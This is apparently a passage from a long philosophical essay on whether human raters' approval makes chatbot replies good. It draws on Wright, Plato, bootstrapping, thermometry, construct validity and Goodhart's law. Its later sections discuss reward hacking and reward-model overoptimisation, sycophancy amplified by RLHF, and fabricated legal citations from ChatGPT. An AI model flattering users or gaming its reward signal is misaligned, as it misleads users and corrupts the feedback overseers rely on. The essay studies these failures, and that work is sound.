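$$\text{If conditions } C \text{ hold, then } \big(x \text{ is } F \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F\big)$$

Here $x$ is the thing, $F$ the quality, $S$ the person judging and $C$ the conditions for judging. For red, the conditions include good light, normal eyesight and attention. Wright put the conditions in front because creating them may change the thing. For example, a red chameleon on a green carpet in the dark may turn green when someone switches on the light.

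Socrates and his opponent could both accept such a statement. Wright held that judgements determine the quality, and don't merely reflect it, only if the statement meets four conditions:

- **A priority.** Anyone who has the concept can know that the statement is true by thinking about it, without doing an experiment.
- **Substantiality.** $C$ must be specific. If it amounts to "whatever it takes to judge correctly", the statement is trivially true of any quality.
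- **Independence.** $C$ must not assume any facts about which things are $F$.
- **The extremal condition.** Nothing explains why the statement meets the other conditions better than the idea that judgements determine the quality.

Wright thought that red passes the test and shape fails it. To judge whether an object is pear-shaped, a person has to look at it from several sides while its shape stays the same. Requiring the shape to stay the same assumes that the object already has one. Several people looking from different sides at once might avoid this problem, but measurement also overrules appearance. A surface is roughly square if its sides and angles measure roughly equal, and we know only from experience that surfaces that look square also measure square. Pain meets every condition except the extremal one. People who judge that they are in pain are right because they feel it, not because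 the judgement creates the pain.

Wright also tried the test on the moral judgement that someone's remark was culpably insensitive. The judge must know the facts, reason without error and accept the right moral principles. But requiring the right principles assumes moral facts and comes close to stipulating that the judge will be correct, so the statement fails on both independence and substantiality. Wright concluded that moral qualities are not like colours, though he didn't think they were like shapes either.

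Johnston raised an objection that would rule out equating even being red with being judged red in good conditions. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of university course notes, presents "John believes that the tomato is red because it is red" as a genuine explanation. If being red amounted to being judged red in good conditions, one could replace the second half of the sentence with "because people in good conditions judge it to be red", and the explanation would be lost. By contrast, "John feels sick because the food is nauseating" explains very little to begin with, so the objection doesn't apply to being nauseating. The objection depends on the principle that two statements are interchangeable in explanations if people can know by reflection that they are equivalent. A defender of Wright could reject that principle. Even with that dispute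 unsettled, one can ask whether "people approved of it because it had the quality" would be informative.

### Funny, pleasant, helpful, true

The view fits jokes in a chatbot's replies well. A joke might count as funny if it amuses people who understand the language and the references, haven't heard it before and are in an ordinary mood. These conditions don't assume that the joke is funny, and it seems clear without any experiment that a joke which amused none of these people wouldn't be. The account fails if it adds the condition that people have a good sense of humour, because finding out who has one requires knowing which jokes are funny. The account also needs to specify the audience. A joke that delights tax lawyers may bore everyone else, so a rater outside the intended audience can still be wrong about whether the joke is funny to that audience.

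Users have even less room for error about whether a reply is pleasant to read, since nobody can sensibly tell someone who enjoyed a reply that it was unpleasant. But a contractor rating replies for other people is predicting whether those people will enjoy them, and can be wrong. A flourish that charms someone comparing two replies may also irritate them by the thirtieth reply of the week, like the showy beauty Hume warned about. Approval settles whether a reply is pleasant only when it comes from the person the reply is for, reading as they normally would.

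Helpfulness depends partly on what the person wants and partly on whether the response works. A tenant who wants a deposit back decides what would count as help, and might reasonably prefer a quick compromise to a long dispute. But the tenant's approval doesn't determine whether a particular letter will get the deposit back. If the letter cites a law that no longer applies, the landlord can ignore it, however much the tenant liked it.

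A defender could also require that the tenant know everything the letter will lead to. The tenant's approval would then be much harder to dispute, but mainly because of the facts the tenant had learned. Some well-informed people still approve of what is bad for them, such as someone who knowingly welcomes advice that keeps them dependent on a partner who mistreats them. Excluding such cases would require that users want the right things for themselves, which raises the same difficulty as requiring that Jones's judge have the right moral principles.

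For most of what people ask chatbots, a rater's approval doesn't make an answer true. If the answer says that a certain medicine is safe with alcohol, an attentive, educated rater with an hour to look it up will often judge correctly, but only experience can show how often. Strengthening the conditions until the rater can't go wrong reduces them to "whatever it takes" to judge correctly. There are exceptions, such as the claim that a joke is funny, whose truth depends on people's amusement. Some pragmatist philosophers have also held that truth in general is what inquirers would agree on in the end, but they mean after investigating for as long as it takes, which is very different from a verdict after two minutes.

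Users often give one click for all four qualities together. A thumbs-up can therefore show conclusively that the reader found a reply pleasant but be weak evidence that the reply was true. A reward model fitted to such clicks cannot separate the two unless the data include replies that are pleasant but false, and ratings that reflect the difference.

### When people's responses change

Simon Blackburn objected to response-dependent accounts of morality by arguing that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would still be wrong, and people would have got worse. The view that approval makes a response good faces a similar problem. If years of flattering chatbots taught people to want flattery, the view would imply that the developers had improved their product by changing its users.

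Yates describes the usual repair, which makes what is good depend on the responses of people as they actually are now, whatever later generations come to like. Peter Railton objects that this rules out some reasonable moral changes. He imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, and a stranger called Bill. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows they are related, and Ed would find talking to Bill more fulfilling. If the responses of present-day people set the standard, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, even though nobody in his world has any reason to care about their kinship.

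A developer faces this problem in practice when this year's raters prefer a different style from last year's. To call the change progress or corruption, the developer needs a reason other than approval, because each group presumably approves of its own taste.

### Satisfying preferences as the aim of alignment

A version of this view appears in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want or ought to want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. The machine should start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from what people do. Russell meant preferences about whole futures, including anything a person might care about, so liking one answer better than another is only a small part of the evidence. Even under his proposal, a system that collected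 clicks by misleading people would fail at its objective.

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several aims that people tend to confuse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a system for betting this month's rent on football. If the chatbot followed his instructions, it would supply one. If it followed the preferences his behaviour reveals, it might send him betting tips every evening, because he always opens them. If it followed his informed preferences, it would do what he would want if he understood the odds. If it served his interests, it would try to keep him in his home, whatever he wanted. If it acted on values, it would also consider his children, who live there too.

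Gabriel found problems with each aim. A system can follow instructions too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. People sometimes prefer what harms them or others, and those with few options may learn to prefer what little they can get. Serving someone's interests requires a theory of what is good for people, and people disagree about moral values. He therefore argued for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. This is still a kind of approval, but people would be approving principles after thinking about them, not individual responses at first sight.

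*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), is a broader attack on the idea that alignment means satisfying preferences, partly on the grounds that a preference leaves out the values behind it. One rater may choose a blunt review of a short story because it is honest, and another because it is brief. They make the same choice, but they would disagree about a long, honest review. Enough varied choices would reveal the difference, as a defender of preferences can answer, but someone has to think of including comparisons in which honesty and brevity conflict.

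The paper also questions whether values always fit on one scale. Someone may be unable to rank a gentle review against a candid one without thinking them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a spelling mistake in the gentle review would make it the better one, but in this case it wouldn't. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent this case, since it gives every response a number and treats an even split as a tie. One reply is that a system has to send some review in the end, but it could also ask which kind the writer wants, and a single score doesn't show why it should ask.

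The most important objection to this view concerns which preferences should count. The standard theory of rational choice requires a person's preferences to be consistent but puts no limit on their content, so a consistent sadist counts as rational. Defenders can appeal to informed or idealised preferences, as Lewis did, but they must then explain what makes the idealisation right. If the explanation is that it removes bad preferences, they are relying on some standard other than preference to decide which ones are bad.

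Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. Under such a standard, an assistant might have to tell a user about a flaw in a business plan even if the user would rather not hear it. Critics could call the proposal paternalistic, because it lets other people's agreement override what the user wants. Its supporters could reply that the agreed standards can include respect for users' choices, as the standards for doctors and lawyers do. A defender of the approval view might add that agreement on standards is just approval at a higher level. That seems right, but a thumbs-up for one reply is then poor evidence of this higher-level approval, since people often dislike a particular result of a rule they support.

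### Ideal approval and actual approval

The plausible versions of the view all rely on approval given under good conditions. Hume required judges to be practised and unprejudiced, Lewis required people to imagine the thing they were valuing as fully as possible, and Gabriel required endorsement on reflection. Training uses the approval that people actually give, often quickly and before they know how the advice will turn out. Even if approval under good conditions is what makes a response good, a rater can approve of a response that would not be approved under those conditions. Adam Smith made a related distinction between receiving praise and deserving it.

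If a good response is one that raters would approve under ideal conditions, the false approval rate can be above zero. It is the share of responses failing that standard that raters nevertheless approve. A rater who reverses a verdict a week later, without new information, can't have given the ideal verdict both times. People who think approval makes a response good and people who think it detects quality must therefore both find out how closely raters' actual approval tracks the approval they would give under ideal conditions.

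## The view that only an independent check can show a signal to be accurate

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor competing before an audience of children over which of them knows what foods are good for the body. He says the doctor would starve to death. A body can seem healthy when it isn't, and often only a doctor or a trainer can tell. The cook takes advantage of this by offering whatever is most pleasant at the moment and passing it off as what is best.

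Later in the dialogue, Socrates expects to fare no better if Athens ever tries him. He compares himself to a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children. The cook reminds the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them swallow bitter drinks, while the cook gave them sweets. The doctor can truthfully answer only that he did it all for their health, and the children shout him down. They are right that the medicine is bitter, but tasting it, however often, can't show them whether it is good for their health. Socrates says that if bodies judged everything by the pleasure it gave them, nobody could tell medicine from cookery.

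On the sceptical view of approval, only an independent check can show that a signal is accurate. For Plato's doctor and cook, that would mean seeing which children were healthier after a year on each diet. This is a better test than Plato's own reason for trusting the doctor more, which was that he had studied the patient's nature and could explain his treatments, whereas the cook could explain nothing. Leibniz's painters may have judged well even though they couldn't explain their judgements, and doctors could once explain at length why bleeding a feverish patient would help.

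### A driver who trusts her fuel gauge

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a way of testing a signal that goes wrong although every step looks reasonable. His example is a driver called Roxanne. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) spreads her reasoning over ten days. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is and no other way of knowing how much fuel she has.

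1. On the first day, Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She believes the gauge, and so believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and infers that the gauge was right.
4. She does the same on the next nine days, whatever the reading.
5. She concludes that a gauge with ten correct readings out of ten is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A gauge stuck at "full" would also have scored ten out of ten, because Roxanne compares each reading only with a belief she took from that reading. A perfect record is certain whether or not the gauge works, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is no evidence either way. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such reasoning "no-lose" because it can't show that the gauge is wrong. Roxanne could test the gauge by noting how many litres it takes to fill the tank, because that number might contradict the reading.

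Barnett contrasts her with Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight. The stranger says yes, but a knave would have said the same. Thomas Reid had compared a similar procedure to asking a man whether he is honest.

The stranger's answer is still slightly informative. If the three types are equally common, a yes raises the chance that he is a knight from 33% to 40%, because half the fools would have said no, but it raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount. Asking a source about itself can thus expose one that errs at random but not one that errs systematically. In the same way, Roxanne might become suspicious if her gauge jumped from a quarter to full overnight, but she could never tell from its readings alone that it always read a quarter too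 high.

### More approval as a test of approval

A developer might test whether raters can recognise correct answers by showing the answers they approved to a second group. If the second group also approves, the developer may conclude that the first group was right. But if both groups make the same mistakes, the developer is repeating Roxanne's reasoning.

The same problem arises later in training, when a developer tests a reward model on human choices it has not seen. A high score shows only that the model predicts approval well, not that the approved answers are correct.

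In *Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Bajaj (2026) describes cases in which a system is failing but every measure in use looks the same as when the system works. One of her examples is a New York attorney who in 2023 filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Reading the citations didn't help him because the invented ones looked real, but looking them up would have shown that the cases didn't exist.

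Bajaj distinguishes failures that people could detect with a check they haven't set up, such as looking up a citation, from failures that no available signal can reveal. When a system has learned to exploit a reward model, she recommends comparing the system's answers with fresh human preferences, which she treats as the gold standard. Fresh preferences could expose a failure like the one in Pong, where the reward model overestimated approval, but not one like the gripper's, where the raters were wrong.

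### Cohen's dilemma

Perhaps Roxanne's mistake was to believe the gauge before she knew it was reliable. In 2002, Stewart Cohen considered a principle that would forbid this. Under the principle, a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. Cohen argued that either accepting or rejecting the principle leads to problems.

Rejecting the view that only an independent check can show a signal to be accurate makes some knowledge too easy to get. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells an example of Cohen's. Cohen's son wants a red table, and worries that the one in the shop may be a white table under red lights. His father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. The conclusion follows, but the boy has learned nothing about the lighting.

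Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it threatens to make knowledge impossible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains. To find out whether raters are reliable about medicine, a developer needs to know that some of their verdicts are correct, perhaps by asking doctors. But the developer must first find out whether the doctors are reliable, perhaps from clinical trials, and then whether the trials are. Since the number of sources is limited, the developer eventually has to go back to one already used. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion.

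William Alston thought that nobody could defend basic sources of belief, such as sight, memory and reasoning, without some circularity. Someone who tests their eyesight by checking a sample of what they have seen must look again. Alston called this epistemic circularity. A person who kept defending the argument's premises would eventually appeal to the reliability of sight, even though it isn't one of those premises.

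Alston didn't think that this ruins the argument. If sight is in fact reliable, the premises are justified and can justify the conclusion. But he compared the argument to offering "a stone instead of bread", because gazing into a crystal ball, if it were reliable, could be shown to be reliable in the same way. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell the sources they can trust from those they can't, and an argument that works equally well for both doesn't help them.

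Reliabilists, including Alston, reject Cohen's principle and hold that people can know something through a reliable process without knowing that the process is reliable. This is plausible for a toddler who sees that the dog is in the garden, and it implies that Roxanne knows how much fuel she has. Critics object that this view also lets her learn too easily that the gauge is reliable. Barnett argues that it is hard to accept her belief about the fuel but reject her conclusion about the gauge. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly doubt that the gauge was right. He thinks her mistake was trusting an untested gauge about the fuel on the first day. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) defend reliabilism by arguing that modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning can block the objection.

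If the reliabilists are right, a rater with a good ear for prose can know that a paragraph is clear without proving that their judgment is reliable. But like Mitchell's defence of emotions, this helps only the rater. The developer still needs to know the rater's record. If Barnett is right, a developer without that record goes wrong the first time they count an answer as correct merely because untested raters approved of it.

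Cohen's dilemma also limits what a sceptic about approval can reasonably demand, because no check is itself beyond doubt. Alston once defended relying on the senses on practical grounds, since people can't investigate anything without them and have no substitute for them. That defence doesn't cover raters' opinions about drug doses, because a developer can look up the dose. The sceptic can therefore trust eyesight and reference books while asking for evidence about raters. The check only has to be unlikely to go wrong in the same cases, and for the same reasons, as the approval.

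### How physicists checked thermometers without a thermometer

Physicists once faced a similar circular problem, which Hasok Chang described in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain that nobody can see temperature, so physicists infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a mercury column. They need a rule that turns heights into temperatures, but testing the rule requires knowing the temperatures already.

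The problem was practical because thermometers disagreed. A maker could mark 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water and divide the space between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. The boiling point was also less fixed than it seemed. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then didn't boil until 112°C.

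In 1772, De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. Where he calculated 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But his calculation assumed that warming water by five degrees takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton denied this, and they couldn't settle the matter without a thermometer they both trusted.

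In the 1840s, Victor Regnault set a more modest test that needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is accurate, instruments of that type must at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of a particular crystal glass read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340 degrees.

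Regnault hadn't proved that air thermometers were accurate, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that someone still had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. But unlike Roxanne's test of her gauge, Regnault's test was possible to fail, and mercury thermometers failed it.

The process began with touch. People came to trust early instruments, which showed only that one thing was hotter than another, because the readings mostly agreed with what their hands felt. Later, people used instruments to correct touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but an instrument shows a single temperature. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Each standard builds on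 an earlier one and has to agree with it in general, but can correct it in particular cases.

Approval might play the role that touch played in measuring temperature. A developer could begin with raters' impressions of which explanations are clear, find that readers given those explanations usually do better on a test of understanding, and then use the test to overrule raters about a particular explanation. But checking whether raters agree is only the equivalent of Regnault's test. If raters contradict each other about a fact, some are wrong, but if they agree, they may all have been misled by the same confident tone. Regnault's test also relied on a thing having only one temperature at a time, but a reply may help one user and not another, so raters who disagree about its helpfulness may both be right.

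### Several qualities, measured in several ways

Psychologists cannot measure anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have had to work out what can count as evidence that a test measures them. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced construct validity for cases where no available standard for the quality is fully adequate. They warned that the supposed standard is sometimes no better than the test. For example, a psychiatrist might call an easy-going patient rigid for straightening a crooked desk blotter, and a test that disagreed with the psychiatrist might be right.

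They used a hypothetical test to show how the evidence builds up. Students with high scores sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, so the test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that high scorers seem tense to their friends, and that they think less efficiently when given painful electric shocks, which fits anxiety. The scores are almost unrelated to career plans or social class, which counts against ambition. No single result is decisive, but together they leave few explanations other than anxiety.

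Cronbach and Meehl cited the thermometer as a legitimate case of bootstrapping. It differs from Roxanne's case because the evidence came from outside the instrument. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and nobody had marked the scale to make that happen.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They recommended measuring at least two qualities by at least two very different methods, because agreement between nearly identical measurements shows only consistency. The different methods should agree about the same quality, and a measure of one quality shouldn't agree too closely with a measure of another.

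A study of schoolchildren from the 1930s shows why both comparisons matter. Children rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the scores depended mostly on the method of measurement. Children may have given classmates they liked high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. However, the word-association test's courtesy scores were barely consistent with themselves, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the children judged badly.

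Raters could confuse helpfulness with agreeableness in the same way. The invented figures below describe two groups of raters who score the same chatbot replies for both qualities. Researchers also measure helpfulness by checking whether each user's problem was solved, and agreeableness by counting how often the reply sides with the user. These two outside measures correlate at 0.1.

| Correlation of the raters' helpfulness scores with | Group A | Group B |
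|---|---|---|
| their own helpfulness scores a week later | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| whether the problem was solved | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| their own agreeableness scores | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| how often the reply sides with the user | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Both groups are equally consistent, so asking them again wouldn't reveal any difference between them. Group A's scores follow the outcome and have little to do with agreeableness. Group B's helpfulness scores follow agreeableness much more closely than they follow the outcome. A reward model fitted to Group B's scores would mostly reward taking the user's side, even though the raters were asked about helpfulness and may have answered sincerely.

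The outside measures can be wrong too. A user's problem may solve itself, or a good letter may fail because the landlord is stubborn. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when two measures of the same quality disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Group B's raters could argue that they were judging helpfulness in a broader sense that includes moral support. They would then have to name a further result to expect if they were right, which researchers could test. For example, users who received the replies the raters preferred might cope better afterwards.

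### From checked answers to unchecked ones

An independent check shows how accurate approval was on the answers checked. Suppose raters approve 1,000 answers, and a developer can check 600 of them, such as sums, quotations and code. The other 400 give advice about careers, illnesses and family quarrels, where nobody knows the right answer. If 540 of the 600 are correct, approval was right 90% of the time on those. The check alone establishes only that between 54% and 94% of all 1,000 answers are correct, because anywhere from none to all of the unchecked 400 could be.

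To narrow that range, the developer has to assume that the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones in whatever makes raters err. This assumption is reasonable if the developer chose the checked answers at random, in which case checking 100 of the 600 supports a good deal of inference about the other 500. The assumption is much less reasonable if answers went unchecked because they were too hard to check.

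Early efforts to measure high temperatures also lacked an independent check. Regnault's comparisons of thermometers stopped at about 340°C, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had measured such heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, but his critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged each of the rival methods to be as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and thought their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement was some evidence of accuracy, because methods that depend on different physical processes are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Agreement among human raters is much weaker evidence when they read the same answer, because a persuasive answer can mislead them all.

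A developer can partly test the assumption that uncheckable questions resemble checkable ones. If raters' accuracy stays at 90% as the checkable questions get harder, the developer has some reason to expect similar accuracy on questions that are slightly harder still. But if it falls from 98% on easy questions to 70% on hard ones, the average is a poor guide to accuracy on even harder questions. Some answers can be checked later, such as whether a tenant will get a deposit back, and assistance may let people check others that they couldn't check alone.

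Human ratings probably contain more errors where they are hard to check. When the results of advice take years to appear, or depend on many other things, raters have seldom learned how their past judgements turned out, and the developer has no record of outcomes to use to correct the ratings.

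## The view that approval loses accuracy when a system is trained to win it

If students who write long essays usually know more, a teacher can use length as a rough sign of knowledge. Once students learn that long essays get better marks, they all write long essays and the sign stops working. Raters' approval may have the same weakness. A developer can check raters against known outcomes to learn how accurately they judged the answers they saw, but training on their approval changes the answers, and the raters may judge the new ones less accurately.

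Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), described a similar weakness in people. He believed that nature gave people both a desire for approval and a desire to deserve it. The desire for approval alone would only make a person wish to appear fit for society, and could lead only to "the affectation of virtue" and "the concealment of vice". People who also want to deserve approval try to see their conduct as others would if they knew everything about it, so they gain nothing by keeping others ignorant. Smith thought that a woman who paints her face should get little pleasure from compliments on her complexion, since they ought to remind her how people would react to her real one.

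In RLHF, an answer earns the same reward whether the rater approves because it is right or because they missed an error. Nothing in the reward corresponds to the desire to deserve approval. However, being good at something is often the easiest way to look good at it. When a housing lawyer rates a chatbot's letters to landlords, getting the law right is probably easier than hiding a mistake from her, but a confident tone may work just as well on a rater who doesn't know the law. Smith's argument therefore applies mainly where raters can't tell real virtue from a show of it.

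One way to win undeserved approval is to make people feel that they understand. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people treat confusion as a signal to keep investigating and the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. People need some rule like this because their time is limited and they could investigate almost any practical question forever. But anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can get them to stop before they find the flaws.

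Nguyen also explains how to produce a feeling of clarity. People who understand a subject can easily sort its parts into categories, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on. A system of ideas that makes all this feel easy will seem clear, whether or not it is true. A conspiracy theory offers an explanation for every event, and a single score for quality of life makes countries easy to rank. People who invent such systems have an advantage over honest explainers, because their systems don't have to fit the facts.

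Suppose a rater compares two explanations of a drug's side effects. One gives a single tidy cause, and the other admits that doctors aren't sure which of several causes matters. If the tidy one feels clearer, the rater may both prefer it and see less need to look it up, so the same feature wins approval and makes any error harder to discover. This can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen points out that harmful surroundings can arise by accident, as when an excellent pastry shop makes it harder for him to eat well. He presents the stopping rule, that people stop inquiring when something feels clear, as a plausible hypothesis, not an established fact, and says people may be able to change such habits slowly.

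### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the remark, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that people use as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a measure can fail.

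The regressional effect comes from choosing the highest score on a noisy measure. The top-rated answer out of a hundred is probably good, but chance probably also raised its rating, so the rating usually overstates how good it is.

The extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which a measure worked. Raters may be right to prefer more detail when answers are one to five sentences long, but a system trained on that preference may write five pages.

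In the causal form of Goodhart's law, a measure is correlated with a quality but doesn't produce it. For example, answers with citations tend to be more accurate because careful writers both check their facts and cite sources. But training a system to add citations doesn't make it check its facts.

The adversarial effect requires an adversary with its own aims. For example, a hotel chain that knows what kind of travel advice raters approve of could fill the web with such advice, all of it recommending its hotels, hoping that chatbots will repeat it. An AI system could also be the adversary if it had its own aims and could predict what raters would approve of.

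Collecting more ratings of each answer reduces the regressional effect but does little about the others.

### How much of a high score is quality

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that an answer's score $S$ is the sum of its quality $Q$ and an error $E$. The two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If an answer has the score $s$ and the quality $q$, its error must be $s - q$, so the probability density of each possible quality is proportional to

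$$\exp\left(-\frac{q^2}{2\sigma_Q^2} - \frac{(s-q)^2}{2\sigma_E^2}\right)$$

This is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where $q/\sigma_Q^2 = (s-q)/\sigma_E^2$. Solving for $q$ gives the expected quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

An answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 if quality and error have equal variances, and 2.4 if the error has a quarter of the variance of quality.

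In this case, choosing answers by score keeps working. With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 10 answers has, on average, a score of about 2.2 and a quality of 1.1, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a quality of 2.3. Choosing from more answers therefore yields better ones, even though the score exaggerates their quality by a growing amount.

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normally distributed errors with errors that follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. In both cases, quality still follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

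| Score | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.1 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, an answer that scores 30 is hardly better than average. Errors that large are rare, but a quality near 30 is practically impossible, so almost all of the score comes from error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve this problem if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A system can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift and no gain in quality, by giving an answer with an enormous error slightly more often than before. This works because the drift required grows with the logarithm of how rare the answer was, while heavy-tailed errors grow faster than that. If errors are light-tailed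 and independent of quality, loosening the penalty leads to higher and higher quality.

The team then examined open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so the catastrophe is possible but they did not observe it. The reassuring half of the result also depends on errors being independent of quality. Raters' errors may not be independent of quality, for instance if false answers are easier to make persuasive than true ones.

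### Reward that rises while quality falls

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models are from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large model's score changed.

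The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The team measured how far the language model had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, and found that these formulas fitted the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

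The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The $a$ term describes the early gains and the $b$ term the losses that later overtake them, so the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

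As in the Pong failure, these curves show reward models diverging from their rater's judgments, which here were correct by definition. If real raters also make mistakes, true quality may peak before their approval does.

Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimised cautiously against the group, for example by using the lowest of their scores. In a similar simulated set-up, this almost eliminated the decline for best-of-$n$. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such groups reduce the problem but don't remove it, because models trained on the same choices share some errors. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one training method, although the exact curves are specific to the 2022 models.

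### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Gao and colleagues measured a general decline. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced one error from raters' choices to a system's behaviour. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. The team studied prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the answers either agree with the user or correct the mistake.

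The last step of RLHF looks for the best balance of reward and drift, and this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $k = 1/\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation pressure, where $\beta$ is the training penalty on drift. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{kr}$, a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

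Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Shapira and colleagues' central theorem gives the change in how often the system agrees:

$$P_k(A = 1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A = 1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{k r}\big)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when, among the answers the model gave before training, agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones. In the version on the right, $p$ is the original share of agreeing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. When the pressure is weak, the change is approximately $k\,p\,(1-p)$ times the average *reward* of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Sycophancy therefore grows under weak pressure if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward, which is the mean-gap condition.

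Suppose 30% of a model's original answers agree with the user's error and the rest correct it, and that agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0.5. At strength 2, agreeing answers get a weight of $e^{2} = 7.39$ and corrections get $e^{1} = 2.72$. Multiplying these weights by the original shares gives $0.3 \times 7.39 = 2.22$ and $0.7 \times 2.72 = 1.90$, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to $2.22/4.12 = 54\%$.

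| Strength of optimisation | Share of answers that agree with the error |
|---|---|
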